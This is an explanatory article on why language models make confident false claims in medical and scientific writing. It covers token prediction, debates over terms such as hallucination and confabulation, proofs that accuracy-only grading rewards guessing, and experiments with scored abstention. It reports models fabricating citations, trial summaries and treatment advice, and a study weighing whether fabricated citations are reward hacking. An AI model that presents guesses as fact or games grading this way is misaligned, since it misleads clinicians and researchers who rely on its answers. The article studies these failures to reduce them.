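# Confident false claims by generative models in medical and scientific writing

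## What a confident false claim is, and how a language model writes text

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, run on language models, and doctors and scientists use them to look up facts, summarise studies and draft papers. The text is nearly always fluent and often correct, but some of it is false and reads just like the rest. For example, a chatbot may cite a paper that nobody wrote or report a result that no trial found. People usually call such an error a hallucination.

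In an early medical case, from February 2023, Salvagno, Taccone and Gerli (2023) proposed ChatGPT as an aid to critical care researchers in *Can artificial intelligence help for scientific writing?* As a sample of its work, they printed its summary of recent studies of extracorporeal membrane oxygenation, in which a machine oxygenates the patient's blood outside the body, as a treatment for cardiac arrest that resists ordinary resuscitation. They advised expert review of ChatGPT's output in general, but their only remarks on this summary were that it might be rather generic and did not compare the studies critically.

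A month later Azamfirei, Kudchadkar and Fackler (2023), in *Large language models and the perils of their hallucinations*, replied that the summary was believable but completely fabricated. ChatGPT then had no access to the internet, and its training text ended in September 2021, so it contained nothing about studies published in 2023. Contrary to the summary, one of the three trials had found no improvement in patients' neurological function. Azamfirei and colleagues described the text as a generic summary of an average study with a given title. When they ran the same prompt again, they got a reply that acknowledged the gap in knowledge.

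That case involved ChatGPT in early 2023. Many current chatbots can search the web or read an article that the user attaches, so a model given a similar request may now have the text. But Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that even state-of-the-art models still produce confident, plausible falsehoods. The old case remains a useful example because it is simple, with the model producing a summary when it had no article to summarise.

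### Why there is always a next word

A language model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its vocabulary is fixed and typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If z_i is the score of token i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

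where T is a setting called temperature. A procedure called decoding then picks one token and appends it to the text, and the calculation starts again on the longer text. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy vocabulary of four tokens. Scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 become, at a temperature of 1, probabilities of about 64, 20, 14 and 2 per cent.

The exponential of any number is positive, so even the token with the negative score gets a share, and the shares always add up to one. Only the differences between scores matter, so subtracting ten from all four scores in the toy example leaves the percentages unchanged. A model with no good candidate therefore still produces a full set of probabilities, which may be flatter than usual, and the decoder picks a token from them.

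Greedy decoding takes the most probable token every time. Sampling draws a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, so the same question can bring different answers. A low temperature concentrates probability on the likeliest tokens, and a high one spreads it more evenly. In the toy example, the leading token's share rises to 87 per cent at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 45 per cent at 2. Other settings remove the least likely tokens before the draw and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to one. All these methods still produce a token, and none adds information. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that temperature does not change the model's knowledge, only how aggressively decoding explores the probabilities already there. A low temperature makes an answer more repeatable, but if the most probable answer is wrong,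 greedy decoding repeats the mistake.

In medical writing, a number usually follows the words "The trial enrolled". If the model learned the size of that particular trial in training, the right number may get most of the probability. If not, the probability spreads over the sizes that similar trials tend to have. The model writes one of these, and the rest of the summary builds on it. The model can also write "I don't know", but only where training has made those tokens probable.

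Training has two stages. In the first, pretraining, developers run the model over a very large collection of books, articles and websites and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, so that it predicts the next token better. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) notes that this text has no labels marking statements as true or false. The model receives only examples of fluent language. It can still learn many facts, because true statements are common in the collection and many follow patterns, but its success is measured by how well it predicts text.

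In post-training, developers adjust the parameters further to turn the predictor into an assistant, using worked examples, graded tasks and human ratings of its replies. Medical papers sometimes confuse this stage with pretraining. *Generative Language Models for Disease Treatment Recommendations*, a 2026 review, found that some authors claimed to have pretrained a model when they had only adjusted an existing one. Developers often use post-training to reduce false statements, though much of the grading rewards guessing over abstaining. Post-training changes which tokens are probable, but the model still writes by repeatedly scoring possible tokens, picking one and appending it to the text.

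### Three features and four forms

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew the date. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

Each of these answers is a confident false claim, meaning that it is false, specific and worded without any sign of doubt. Specific detail makes a claim look like knowledge. Kalai and colleagues contrast a bluff such as "September 30" with the vaguer "Sometime in autumn". Specificity is a matter of degree. The cardiac-arrest summary gave little detail, but it attributed a result to a named trial, which was enough for a reader to rely on it or check it. The word "confident" describes the text and does not imply that the program feels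 certain. Assured wording is normal in chatbot answers, which rarely include verbal signals of how reliable they are, as Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) observe in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*

A confident false claim can be dangerous in medicine. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 article on infectious-disease consultation, describes a treatment plan that the model GPT-3.5 wrote for a patient with HIV and cryptococcal meningitis, a fungal infection of the membranes around the brain. The plan was detailed and well organised, and a non-specialist might have found it sound. But it recommended starting antiretroviral drugs immediately, and a randomised trial had shown that this led to more deaths than waiting.

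Confident false claims in medical and scientific text take four main forms:

- A fabricated reference is a citation whose title matches no existing publication. Emsley (2023), in *ChatGPT*, requested literature on the thalamus and antipsychotic treatment, received five references and could trace only two.
- An invented fact is a false statement about the world, with or without a source attached. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, asked a model what the protein STARD10 does; it transfers lipids, but the answer described a regulator of the mTOR pathway, which helps control cell growth.
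- An elaborated false premise starts with an error in the user's question, which the answer then develops. de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, give the prompt "Explain why vaccines cause autism", which invites a mechanism for something that does not happen.
- A distorted summary attributes to a real source a finding that the source never reported, as ChatGPT's summary did with the cardiac-arrest trial.

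Readers can usually detect a fabricated reference by searching a literature index, but if the paper exists and the model has distorted its content, they have to open the paper to find the error. Emsley noticed this after he asked ChatGPT about studies he knew, including his own, and found some of the answers plainly wrong.

Other classifications group errors differently. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a 2026 review, sorts errors largely by whether they conflict with the facts, the context or the user's input, and adds a class for faulty citations. *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging*, also from 2026, finds that definitions of hallucination vary between publications and sometimes contradict one another. Two published hallucination rates may therefore measure different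 things.

### Abstention, null response, calibration and kinds of error

A model abstains when it gives a reply such as "I don't know" instead of an answer. Any count of a model's errors should be reported with its abstentions, as OpenAI shows with two of its own models on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, abstained on 1 per cent of the questions, answered 24 per cent correctly and got 75 per cent wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52 per cent, answered 22 per cent correctly and got 26 per cent wrong. The two models answered almost the same share correctly and differed mainly in how often they abstained instead of giving a wrong answer.

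A search system compares a query with stored records and returns a null response if none match. Emsley searched PubMed, the main index of biomedical literature, for the three missing papers but did not find them. When a chatbot declines to answer, its reply may look similar, but the model generates it token by token like any other sentence.

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* uses the example of weather forecasting, where rain falls on 30 per cent of the days that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance of rain. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day can be well calibrated with little knowledge, but the forecasts don't show which days are more likely to be wet. Likewise, a model could be ignorant of a subject and still be well calibrated, provided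 its confidence in that subject was low.

Errors can also be random or systematic. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, it sometimes named the right variant of the KRAS protein, G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D, under identical instructions. This error is random, and asking again can reveal it. A model that has learned a common misconception from its training text may instead make a systematic error, giving the same wrong answer every time, so repeating the question only makes the answer look reliable. The birthday test showed both kinds of error, since the date varied between attempts but was wrong in all three. Repeating the question would have shown a user that none of the dates could be trusted, but averaging them would not have given a more accurate one.

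### What to call it

In psychiatry, a hallucination is a sensory experience without an external stimulus. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object that language models have no sensory experiences, so the word suggests a consciousness for which there is no evidence. Hatem, Simmons and Thornton (2023), in *A Call to Address AI "Hallucinations"*, add that it can stigmatise people who hallucinate, and they prefer "AI misinformation". The word also suggests an unintended malfunction for which nobody in particular is accountable. Farquhar and colleagues consider the term too broad but accept that its wide use points to an important phenomenon.

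Smith and colleagues favour "confabulation", the production of false memories without any intention to deceive. The word comes from the clinic, where patients with dementia or Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder, may fill gaps in memory with invented details and believe them. It also implies that the speaker is not to blame. However, researchers define the term differently. De Boer and colleagues consider a model that repeats an error from its training text to be misinformed, not confabulating. Farquhar and colleagues reserve the term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, like the sotorasib example. A deeper problem is that "confabulation" suggests that something special happens when the output is false, although the model produces true sentences by the same prediction of tokens.

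Emsley, who edits the journal *Schizophrenia*, used harsher terms, calling his experience one of fabrications and falsifications. The US Office of Research Integrity uses these terms for research misconduct. Fabrication means making up data or results, and falsification means manipulating or omitting them so that the record misrepresents the research. The terms describe the output well, but they also imply an accusation, and it is unclear who should face it. Emsley allowed that "confabulation" would be better if one assumes no malice. Responsibility was also at issue in *Correction to: Can artificial intelligence help for scientific writing?* (Salvagno, Taccone and Gerli, 2023), which amended the original paper's list of authors in March 2023 because authorship entails accountability, and nobody can effectively hold a language model accountable. The three human authors took full responsibility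 for the text.

In 2024 the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater proposed the term "bullshit", in the sense of Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit*. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* reprints the central passage. A liar misrepresents the facts or their own beliefs, whereas a bullshitter misrepresents what they are doing and may even say something true. Hicks and colleagues argue that a system built to produce likely text is indifferent to truth, as a bullshitter is. They separate "soft" bullshit, which requires only this indifference, from "hard" bullshit, which also requires an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing. They are sure only that ChatGPT produces the soft kind. On their account, the term also covers correct answers, and people who use the output without caring whether it is true share the blame.

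Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, replies that Frankfurt's complaint was a moral one about speakers who put an ulterior motive ahead of truth. If the definition leaves out that motive, an actor rehearsing a script is also bullshitting. Routledge also denies that the output has no connection with truth. A compass follows only the Earth's magnetic field but still helps a walker find north, and the most probable word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" is also the correct one. The first objection applies to the soft definition, which does seem too broad. The compass comparison holds where the training text is rich and consistent, as it is for Shakespeare. For the result of one obscure trial, the training text may contain no reliable pattern, and medical researchers are most likely to want help with questions of that kind.

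*Large language models as cognitive shortcuts*, a 2026 article, rejects the terms "hallucination", "confabulation" and "bullshit" on the ground that they assume perception, agency or motives that the models lack. Wachter and colleagues avoid most of that argument by focusing on the companies that provide the models. They use "careless speech" to mean speech without appropriate care for truth. A program's output can fit this description even if the program intends nothing. They apply the term especially to subtle errors and oversimplifications in a confident tone, which they consider a greater risk than obvious hallucinations. They attribute the lack of care to the providers and propose that providers have a legal duty to take such care.

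## Why training and grading reward a guess over "I don't know"

In their *Nature* paper of April 2026, Kalai and colleagues trace a model's false statements to two stages of its development. Pretraining produces a model that makes mistakes about facts that follow no pattern, even if every sentence in the training text is true. Later training removes many of these mistakes, but most of the tests that developers use to compare models give no more credit for "I don't know" than for a wrong answer, so a model scores better by guessing.

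In November 2025, three chatbots were asked what the letters PGGB stand for. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". PGGB stands for the Production Guild of Great Britain. None of the chatbots said it didn't know or asked for more context.

### From judging statements to writing them

In their argument about pretraining, Kalai and colleagues compare a language model, which has to write valid statements, with a classifier, which only has to sort existing statements into valid ones and errors. They prove that any language model can also serve as a classifier, and that if it classifies badly, the text it writes must contain errors.

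The proof starts with a set of plausible statements, such as all possible claims about people's birthdays. Some are valid, and |V| is their number. The rest are errors, and |E| is their number. An admission of ignorance counts as valid, and the training text contains no errors at all. The classifier's test is an equal mixture of statements from the same source as the training text and errors picked at random. To classify a statement, one calculates the probability that the language model would write it and accepts the statement if that probability is above 1/|E|. According to Theorem 1,

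err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The left-hand side, err, is the generative error rate, the chance that a statement written by the model is false. The term err_iiv ("iiv" stands for "is it valid") is the misclassification rate, the share of the test that the classifier gets wrong. If the classifier gets 10 per cent of the test wrong, the model's generative error rate is at least about 20 per cent, minus two corrections.

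The correction |V|/|E| is small when wrong responses far outnumber valid ones. A question about one person's birthday has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so the correction is about half a percentage point. The other correction, δ, measures a mismatch between the model and the text it learned from. For the statements to which the model gives a probability above the threshold, δ is the difference between their total probability under the model and their share of real text.

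The factor of two arises because errors and valid statements each make up half the test. Suppose the classifier accepts an error because the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. All errors are equally likely to appear in the test, so this one makes up only 1/(2|E|) of it, less than half the probability the model gives it. The classifier can also reject a valid statement because the model gives it too little probability. If such statements make up 5 per cent of the test, they make up 10 per cent of real text, so a model with a small δ must also put about 10 per cent of its probability below the threshold. Almost all of that goes to errors, because there are few valid statements by comparison and each one below the threshold gets at most 1/|E|.

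The theorem needs a way to exclude programs that never make an error. Kalai and colleagues note in the 2025 preprint that a program that always writes "I don't know" is never wrong, and neither is one that copies sentences from an error-free collection. Neither program matches the distribution of text in general, which is the goal of pretraining, and in both cases δ is large enough to cancel the bound. In an ordinary pretrained model, δ should be small. If the model gave the statements above the threshold too much total probability, scaling down all their probabilities would improve its predictions, and training is designed to find such improvements.

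Theorem 1 lets us explain why models write false statements by asking why classifiers fail, which researchers have studied for decades. Spelling follows patterns, so a good model can learn to tell correct spellings from misspellings. Some failures occur because the model is poorly suited to the task. DeepSeek-V3, asked ten times for the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3 each time, though there is only one. One likely reason is that language models process tokens rather than letters. Other failures occur because the facts follow no pattern. A model can't work out from a trial's name how many patients it enrolled, the way it can tell from the ending "-mab" that a drug is a monoclonal antibody.

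### Estimating what the training text left out

For facts without a pattern, the error rate depends on how many of them are missing from the training text. We can't count missing facts directly, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate their share, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 in a paper on populations of species. Suppose a naturalist nets 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are each the only one of their species in the sample. The chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is then about 20 per cent. A species netted only once was nearly missed, so if there are many of these, the sample probably missed many others.

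*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) applied this estimate to language models, and the *Nature* paper extends the result to models that receive questions and can abstain. The singleton rate is the share of training examples that state a fact found only once in the training data. For facts that follow no pattern, a calibrated pretrained model should make errors at about this rate or higher.

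A medical example is a very large training collection in which each statement links a rare disease to the gene that causes it, out of 500 candidate genes. A fifth of the statements concern a disease that the collection mentions only once, so the singleton rate is 20 per cent. If the diseases people ask about follow the same distribution as those in the collection, about 20 per cent of their questions will concern a disease that it never mentions. Even if the model remembers the answers to the other 80 per cent, it has only one chance in 500 of guessing the gene for a missing disease, so if it always guesses, it gets about 20 per cent of all the questions wrong.

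Theorem 1 gives the same figure. The model's training cannot depend on answers it never saw, so the proof treats those answers as if they were drawn at random after training. A classifier can only guess on such facts, so it is wrong half the time. That adds 10 percentage points to the misclassification rate, and doubling it gives 20.

The errors in this example fall on diseases missing from the training data. A model with a perfect memory would answer correctly about the diseases mentioned once, which only indicate how many others are missing. A real model will also forget some of what it read once. The singleton rate weights each disease by how often it is mentioned, so a disease with a thousand mentions contributes a thousand examples. People who ask mostly about obscure conditions will therefore meet more errors than the rate suggests.

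Theorem 3 gives the exact bound. With a probability of at least 99 per cent,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the singleton rate, min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of training examples. In the gene example, each question has 499 wrong answers, so the first correction is 0.4 percentage points. The next one allows for bad luck in sampling and is large unless N is very large. It comes to about 12 points with a million examples and 1.5 points with 100 million. If δ is zero, the guaranteed minimum is therefore about 8 per cent in the first case and 18 per cent in the second.

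Kalai and colleagues show in the paper's supplement that the bound cannot be much higher. They describe a simple calibrated program that memorises every answer it has seen. On other questions, it abstains as often as the source of the training text does and otherwise picks an answer at random. Its error rate is at most about the singleton rate. The program also shows why adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text does not solve the problem. A model that imitates the text learns to abstain as often as the text does, but it may still guess when it lacks the answer.

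Experiments support the general relationship, though not the exact numbers. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) trained very simple models, which predict each item only from the one before it, on 10,000 film records. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the rate of false records rose almost linearly from about 0 to 50 per cent. The slope is only a half, but the theorem subtracts miscalibration, which also rose.

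Miao and Kearns then trained small versions of two older language models, T5 and GPT-2, on invented biographies. In the smallest T5 model, repeating 5 per cent of the training examples ten times late in training cut false statements by about 40 per cent. The repetition made the model overconfident about some facts it had learned, so it produced fewer statements it had not learned. In the GPT-2 models, late repetition increased false statements, and early repetition reduced them by only 8 to 10 per cent. All these models are tiny by current standards, and the facts were much tidier than those in medical literature.

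Observations of larger models also fit the singleton account. Kalai and colleagues point out that models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because the training text mentions each capital many times. *New sources of inaccuracy* describes a study in which ChatGPT invented only 0.6 per cent of its references on scientific topics with a broad consensus, a much lower rate than in earlier studies. However, the account fits references in general badly, since models still invent them even though most publications appear many times in the training text.

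### What the bound leaves open

Theorem 3 describes a simplified world in which each question has one correct answer, drawn at random and independently of the others, and there is only one way to write it. With real rare diseases, a gene's known function may suggest which disease it causes, so an informed guess can be right more often than one time in 500. Other simplifications make the bound too low, since real training text contains errors and states the same fact in many ways.

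A more basic limit is that the bound concerns models that are calibrated in an unusual sense, meaning that their probabilities match the frequencies in text rather than their own accuracy. A model that abstains far more often than its training text does may represent its uncertainty accurately and still be badly calibrated in this sense. For such a model δ is large, and the theorem no longer sets a minimum error rate.

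Post-training can produce such a model. Kalai and Vempala warn that their bound "should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable". They reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on a multiple-choice exam, in which the model's probabilities matched its accuracy closely before post-training and less closely afterwards. They regard a loss of calibration as a tradeoff for fewer false statements. The *Nature* paper goes further and predicts that a well-behaved assistant will be poorly calibrated. The theory of pretraining therefore explains why models tend to make things up, but not why finished products still do.

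### What a guess earns

Suppose a model assigns a 40 per cent probability to 5 mg being the correct dose of a drug. Under plain accuracy, a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, so answering "5 mg" has an expected score of 0.4, while answering "I don't know" scores 0. Guessing would still have the higher expected score if the probability were only 1 per cent. In the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice on any test that marks answers simply as right or wrong and gives no credit for abstaining, because some answer always has a chance of being right.

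Now suppose that each error costs 3 points. The expected score for the guess is

0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4

and abstaining, which still earns 0, is better. In general, with a probability p of being right and a penalty L for an error, a guess earns p − (1 − p)L on average. This is positive only if p is greater than

t = L/(1 + L)

A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50 per cent, a penalty of 3 gives 75 per cent, and a penalty of 9 gives 90 per cent. With no penalty the threshold is zero, so guessing always gives the better expected score. For the drug dose, any penalty above two-thirds of a point makes abstaining the better choice.

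An examiner can reward abstention instead of penalising errors. If a correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns t points and a wrong answer earns nothing, the model should guess under the same conditions as it would with the penalty. At a threshold of 75 per cent, a model with a 40 per cent chance of getting the dose right earns 0.4 points on average by guessing and 0.75 by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues used this version in their main experiment because they thought its incentives were easier to understand.

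To see how common it is to grade only on accuracy, they examined ten influential tests from popular leaderboards (public rankings of models). Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. An unhelpful reply gets 3 or 4, but a fair reply that contains hallucinations can get 5 or 6, so a model may still score higher by making something up. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) reports the same problem in four older tests that are still prominent, MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K. The first two are multiple-choice, so a model that knows nothing still gains by picking an option at random.

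Test scores influence models because developers use them to choose training data, methods and the version to release. If a technique makes a model abstain when unsure but lowers its accuracy, the model falls in the rankings, and the team has a reason to leave the technique out. Adding a separate test for hallucinations does little to help while the main scores still favour guessing.

### An experiment with stated penalties

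Kalai and colleagues propose using open rubrics, which state the scoring rule in each question. For example, a question could specify that abstaining earns 75 per cent credit, so the model should answer only if it is more than 75 per cent likely to be right. If an examiner deducts points without telling the model, the rubric is closed. Some standardised exams have long deducted marks for wrong answers, according to OpenAI's summary of the work, but students sitting those exams know the rules, while language models usually don't.

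An experiment in February 2026 tested whether a given scoring rule would encourage a developer to adopt a simple safeguard. It used the 4,326 factual questions in SimpleQA and four models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Under the safeguard, each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first one. Otherwise it abstained.

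The table shows each model's mean score without the check and then with it.

| Model | Closed rubric, no penalty | Closed rubric, penalty 1 | Open rubric, no penalty | Open rubric, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
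| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

With a penalty of 1, the score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so readers can also calculate the error rates from the closed-rubric columns. Gemini 3 Pro got about 28 per cent of the questions wrong without the check and about 9 per cent with it. Most users would welcome that change, but accuracy fell from 0.71 to 0.61, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check. Under an open rubric with a penalty of 1, the check raised Gemini's score from 0.46 to 0.55 and raised the other three models' scores too.

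The penalty explains most of this reversal, since the check also improved all four scores when the examiner applied a penalty of 1 without telling the models. Telling the models about the penalty let them take it into account even without the check, which raised scores most clearly for GPT-5 (from 0.05 to 0.18) and Grok 4 (from 0.02 to 0.22).

An open rubric can also state that errors carry no penalty and that the model should always guess. In that condition the check no longer lowered accuracy, but the check itself had changed. Abstaining would have been pointless, so the model picked the better of its two answers instead. The result shows that a cautious model need not lose accuracy if it guesses when the rubric favors guessing, but not that the original check does not lower accuracy.

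The two small OpenAI models from the earlier SimpleQA comparison were tested again. With no stated rule, the more cautious GPT-5-mini again had lower accuracy than o4-mini, at 16.0 per cent against 20.6. When the instructions told both models to guess, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and scored higher, at 21.8 per cent against 20.2, so its lower accuracy in the first test had reflected caution rather than a lack of knowledge.

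### Objections to open rubrics

People who use chatbots rarely state a penalty for errors. A doctor who asks for a dose does not add that a wrong answer will be penalised nine times as heavily as a right one is rewarded. Kalai and colleagues concede that closed rubrics are closer to real use. A hospital could put a threshold in its chatbot's standing instructions, but a model that follows stated thresholds well may still guess when nobody states one. Kalai and colleagues also mention that the examiner could set a suitable penalty for each question and leave the model to work out how serious an error would be. That would test medical judgement better, although people would have to agree on how much harm each error does.

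Telling a model the penalty for a wrong answer is also not enough, because a model can't follow a threshold of 90 per cent without some usable signal of how likely it is to be right. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. They abstained more in nearly every case as the threshold rose, but not enough.

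Another weakness of the theory is that it classifies every reply as right, wrong or an abstention. A pharmacist might answer, "Probably 5 mg, but check the label", which is neither a plain assertion nor a refusal and may be the most useful reply. The paper favors adapting tests to such hedged language but leaves it out for simplicity. The theory also counts a longer text as an error if it contains one falsehood, even if the text is a trial summary with nine correct claims out of ten. A writer could fix that summary by leaving out the doubtful claim, but a test that only distinguishes answers from abstentions cannot reward this.

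Asking models to state their confidence in each answer would help only partly. Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test of academic knowledge, does this and reports how closely the stated confidence matches the model's accuracy. But a model that was always wrong and always stated 0 per cent confidence would match perfectly. As Kalai and colleagues note, some users ignore low-confidence warnings, so it may be better to withhold the answer.

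Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, and the paper focuses on tests that the whole field uses. But developers can reward abstention in their own training, however leaderboards score it. The leaderboards may discourage a company from doing so, but the company is still responsible for choosing to release a model that presents guesses as fact.

### Do incentives cause the guessing?

The expected-score calculation proves that guessing raises a model's average score under plain accuracy, but not that current models guess for this reason. To test that, researchers would have to change the reward and see whether the model's behaviour changed.

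*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that gave models credit for answering "I don't know" during reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a score for each attempt. A moderate reward cut wrong answers significantly without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models. Rewards can therefore teach a model to abstain, but the experiment does not establish how much of the guessing in commercial chatbots comes from their developers' pursuit of benchmark scores.

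*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) gives more mixed evidence. Naboulsi put 900 questions on law, medicine and other academic subjects to twelve versions of openly available models from successive stages of training. On questions about real but obscure works, the estimated share of responses with a fabricated or unsupported citation rose from 4.8 per cent after pretraining to 56.7 per cent after the last stage of post-training. Asking for at least two citations also raised the rate in post-trained models, from 34 to 74 per cent, and the medical questions showed the same pattern as the rest. When the prompt said that admitting uncertainty was better than guessing, the share of responses with any citation fell from 68 to 32 per cent.

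The pretrained models seldom cited anything, and one of them gave a citation in only 5 per cent of its responses. It had little opportunity to fabricate one, so its low rate doesn't show that pretraining is harmless or that post-training creates the problem. Before collecting any data, Naboulsi predicted that fabrication would rise most steeply on the obscure works, where the incentive to bluff is strongest, but it did not. Post-trained models may have learned that citations earn approval, or they may follow instructions better and supply citations because the user asked for them. Naboulsi concludes that the reward is a possible but unproven cause.

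Human ratings, like benchmarks, can reward a guess over "I don't know". *I-CALM* (2026) cites earlier research in which training on human ratings amplified overconfident language. If raters prefer a definite answer and don't check it, a model can learn to sound sure even if every public benchmark penalises errors.

Some rankings now report guessing separately. The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes both accuracy and a hallucination rate for its factual test, AA-Omniscience. According to the website Live in the Future, in spring 2026 GPT-5.5 achieved the highest accuracy yet on this test, 57 per cent, but gave a wrong answer nearly nine times out of ten when it lacked the knowledge. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that by November Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate of all models that answered at least 45 per cent of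 the questions correctly. The two results may come from different versions of the test, so the size of the gap between them means little. But they fit the claim that accuracy and the tendency to guess are separate qualities, and that a ranking by accuracy alone would hide the difference.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that no change in training or grading could solve the problem. They use a method called diagonalisation, which starts with a table that has a row for every possible language model and a column for every possible question. They define the correct answer to question 1 as different from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as different from model 2's, and so on down the diagonal. Every model in the table is then wrong at least once. A similar construction makes each model wrong on infinitely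 many questions, whatever its design or training data.

The proof by Xu and colleagues is valid, but it has little bearing on confident false claims in medicine. They choose the correct answers specifically so that the models will get them wrong, and there is no reason to expect facts about drugs and diseases to follow that pattern. They also count any departure from the single correct output as a hallucination, including an answer of "I don't know" to a question about a drug dose. Kalai and colleagues count that answer as valid, so part of the dispute is about what "hallucination" means.

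Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem and prove a stronger version, but deny that it explains practical failures. An infinite set of questions can have a tiny probability of being asked. For example, there are infinitely many questions longer than a million words, and almost nobody asks one. Suzuki and colleagues prove that with enough good training data and a suitable algorithm, the probability of a hallucination can be as close to zero as one likes. They blame the data or the algorithm when a model makes things up in practice. Their result is of limited practical use, however, because "enough" data may be far more than anyone has. The data are not enough, for instance, when a question concerns a trial that the training text never mentions.

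Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, combine several arguments that hallucination is inevitable. One relies on Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop. A language model that tries to answer all such questions must get infinitely many wrong. But their theorem covers only models that answer yes or no, so it again leaves out abstention. Another argument, closer to medical practice, is that arbitrary facts cannot be compressed into a rule, so a model has to memorise each one, and a finite model cannot memorise an unlimited number. This agrees with the singleton account that some gaps in knowledge are unavoidable. Mohsin and colleagues also list tests that reward guessing among the causes of hallucination.

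These arguments show that every model will lack some knowledge, but they do not show that it must give false answers. According to OpenAI's summary, accuracy will never reach 100 per cent because some questions have no answer that a model could find, but hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain. The summary adds that abstaining may be easier for a small model. A model that has learned no Māori can decline a question in Māori, whereas one that has learned a little has to judge whether it has learned enough to answer.

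A model that abstains to avoid errors may also withhold correct answers. The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues cites theoretical work showing that, for many kinds of language, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce some valid ones. A medical chatbot that refused every question would make no false claims, but it would also withhold correct doses it could have given.

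## How a model signals, or fails to signal, that it does not know

A model can abstain at the right times only if some internal signal separates the questions it can answer from those it can't. Researchers have found such signals in several models, but they have also found that a model can have one and still write a confident false answer.

### A default of declining

Anthropic looked for these signals in its small model Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in October 2024. A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, which successive layers update before the last layer scores the possible next tokens. Individual numbers rarely have a clear meaning, so Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, trained a more readable substitute for part of the model. It uses 30 million features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept, such as a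 sport or a first name. The researchers traced how active features strengthened or weakened one another, then checked their explanation by changing those features in the original model.

Haiku did not recognise the name Michael Batkin. When used as a plain text predictor, it completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with the guess "Pickleball". When asked the same thing in a chat format, it apologised and wrote that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure by that name.

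In the trace of this apology, features that respond to any exchange between a user and an assistant activate a group of "can't answer" features, which make an apology the likely opening. The assistant therefore declines by default, a result that Anthropic called counter-intuitive. The name's tokens activate "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" group. The question also activates features that favour naming a sport, but they are too weak to outweigh the "can't answer" features.

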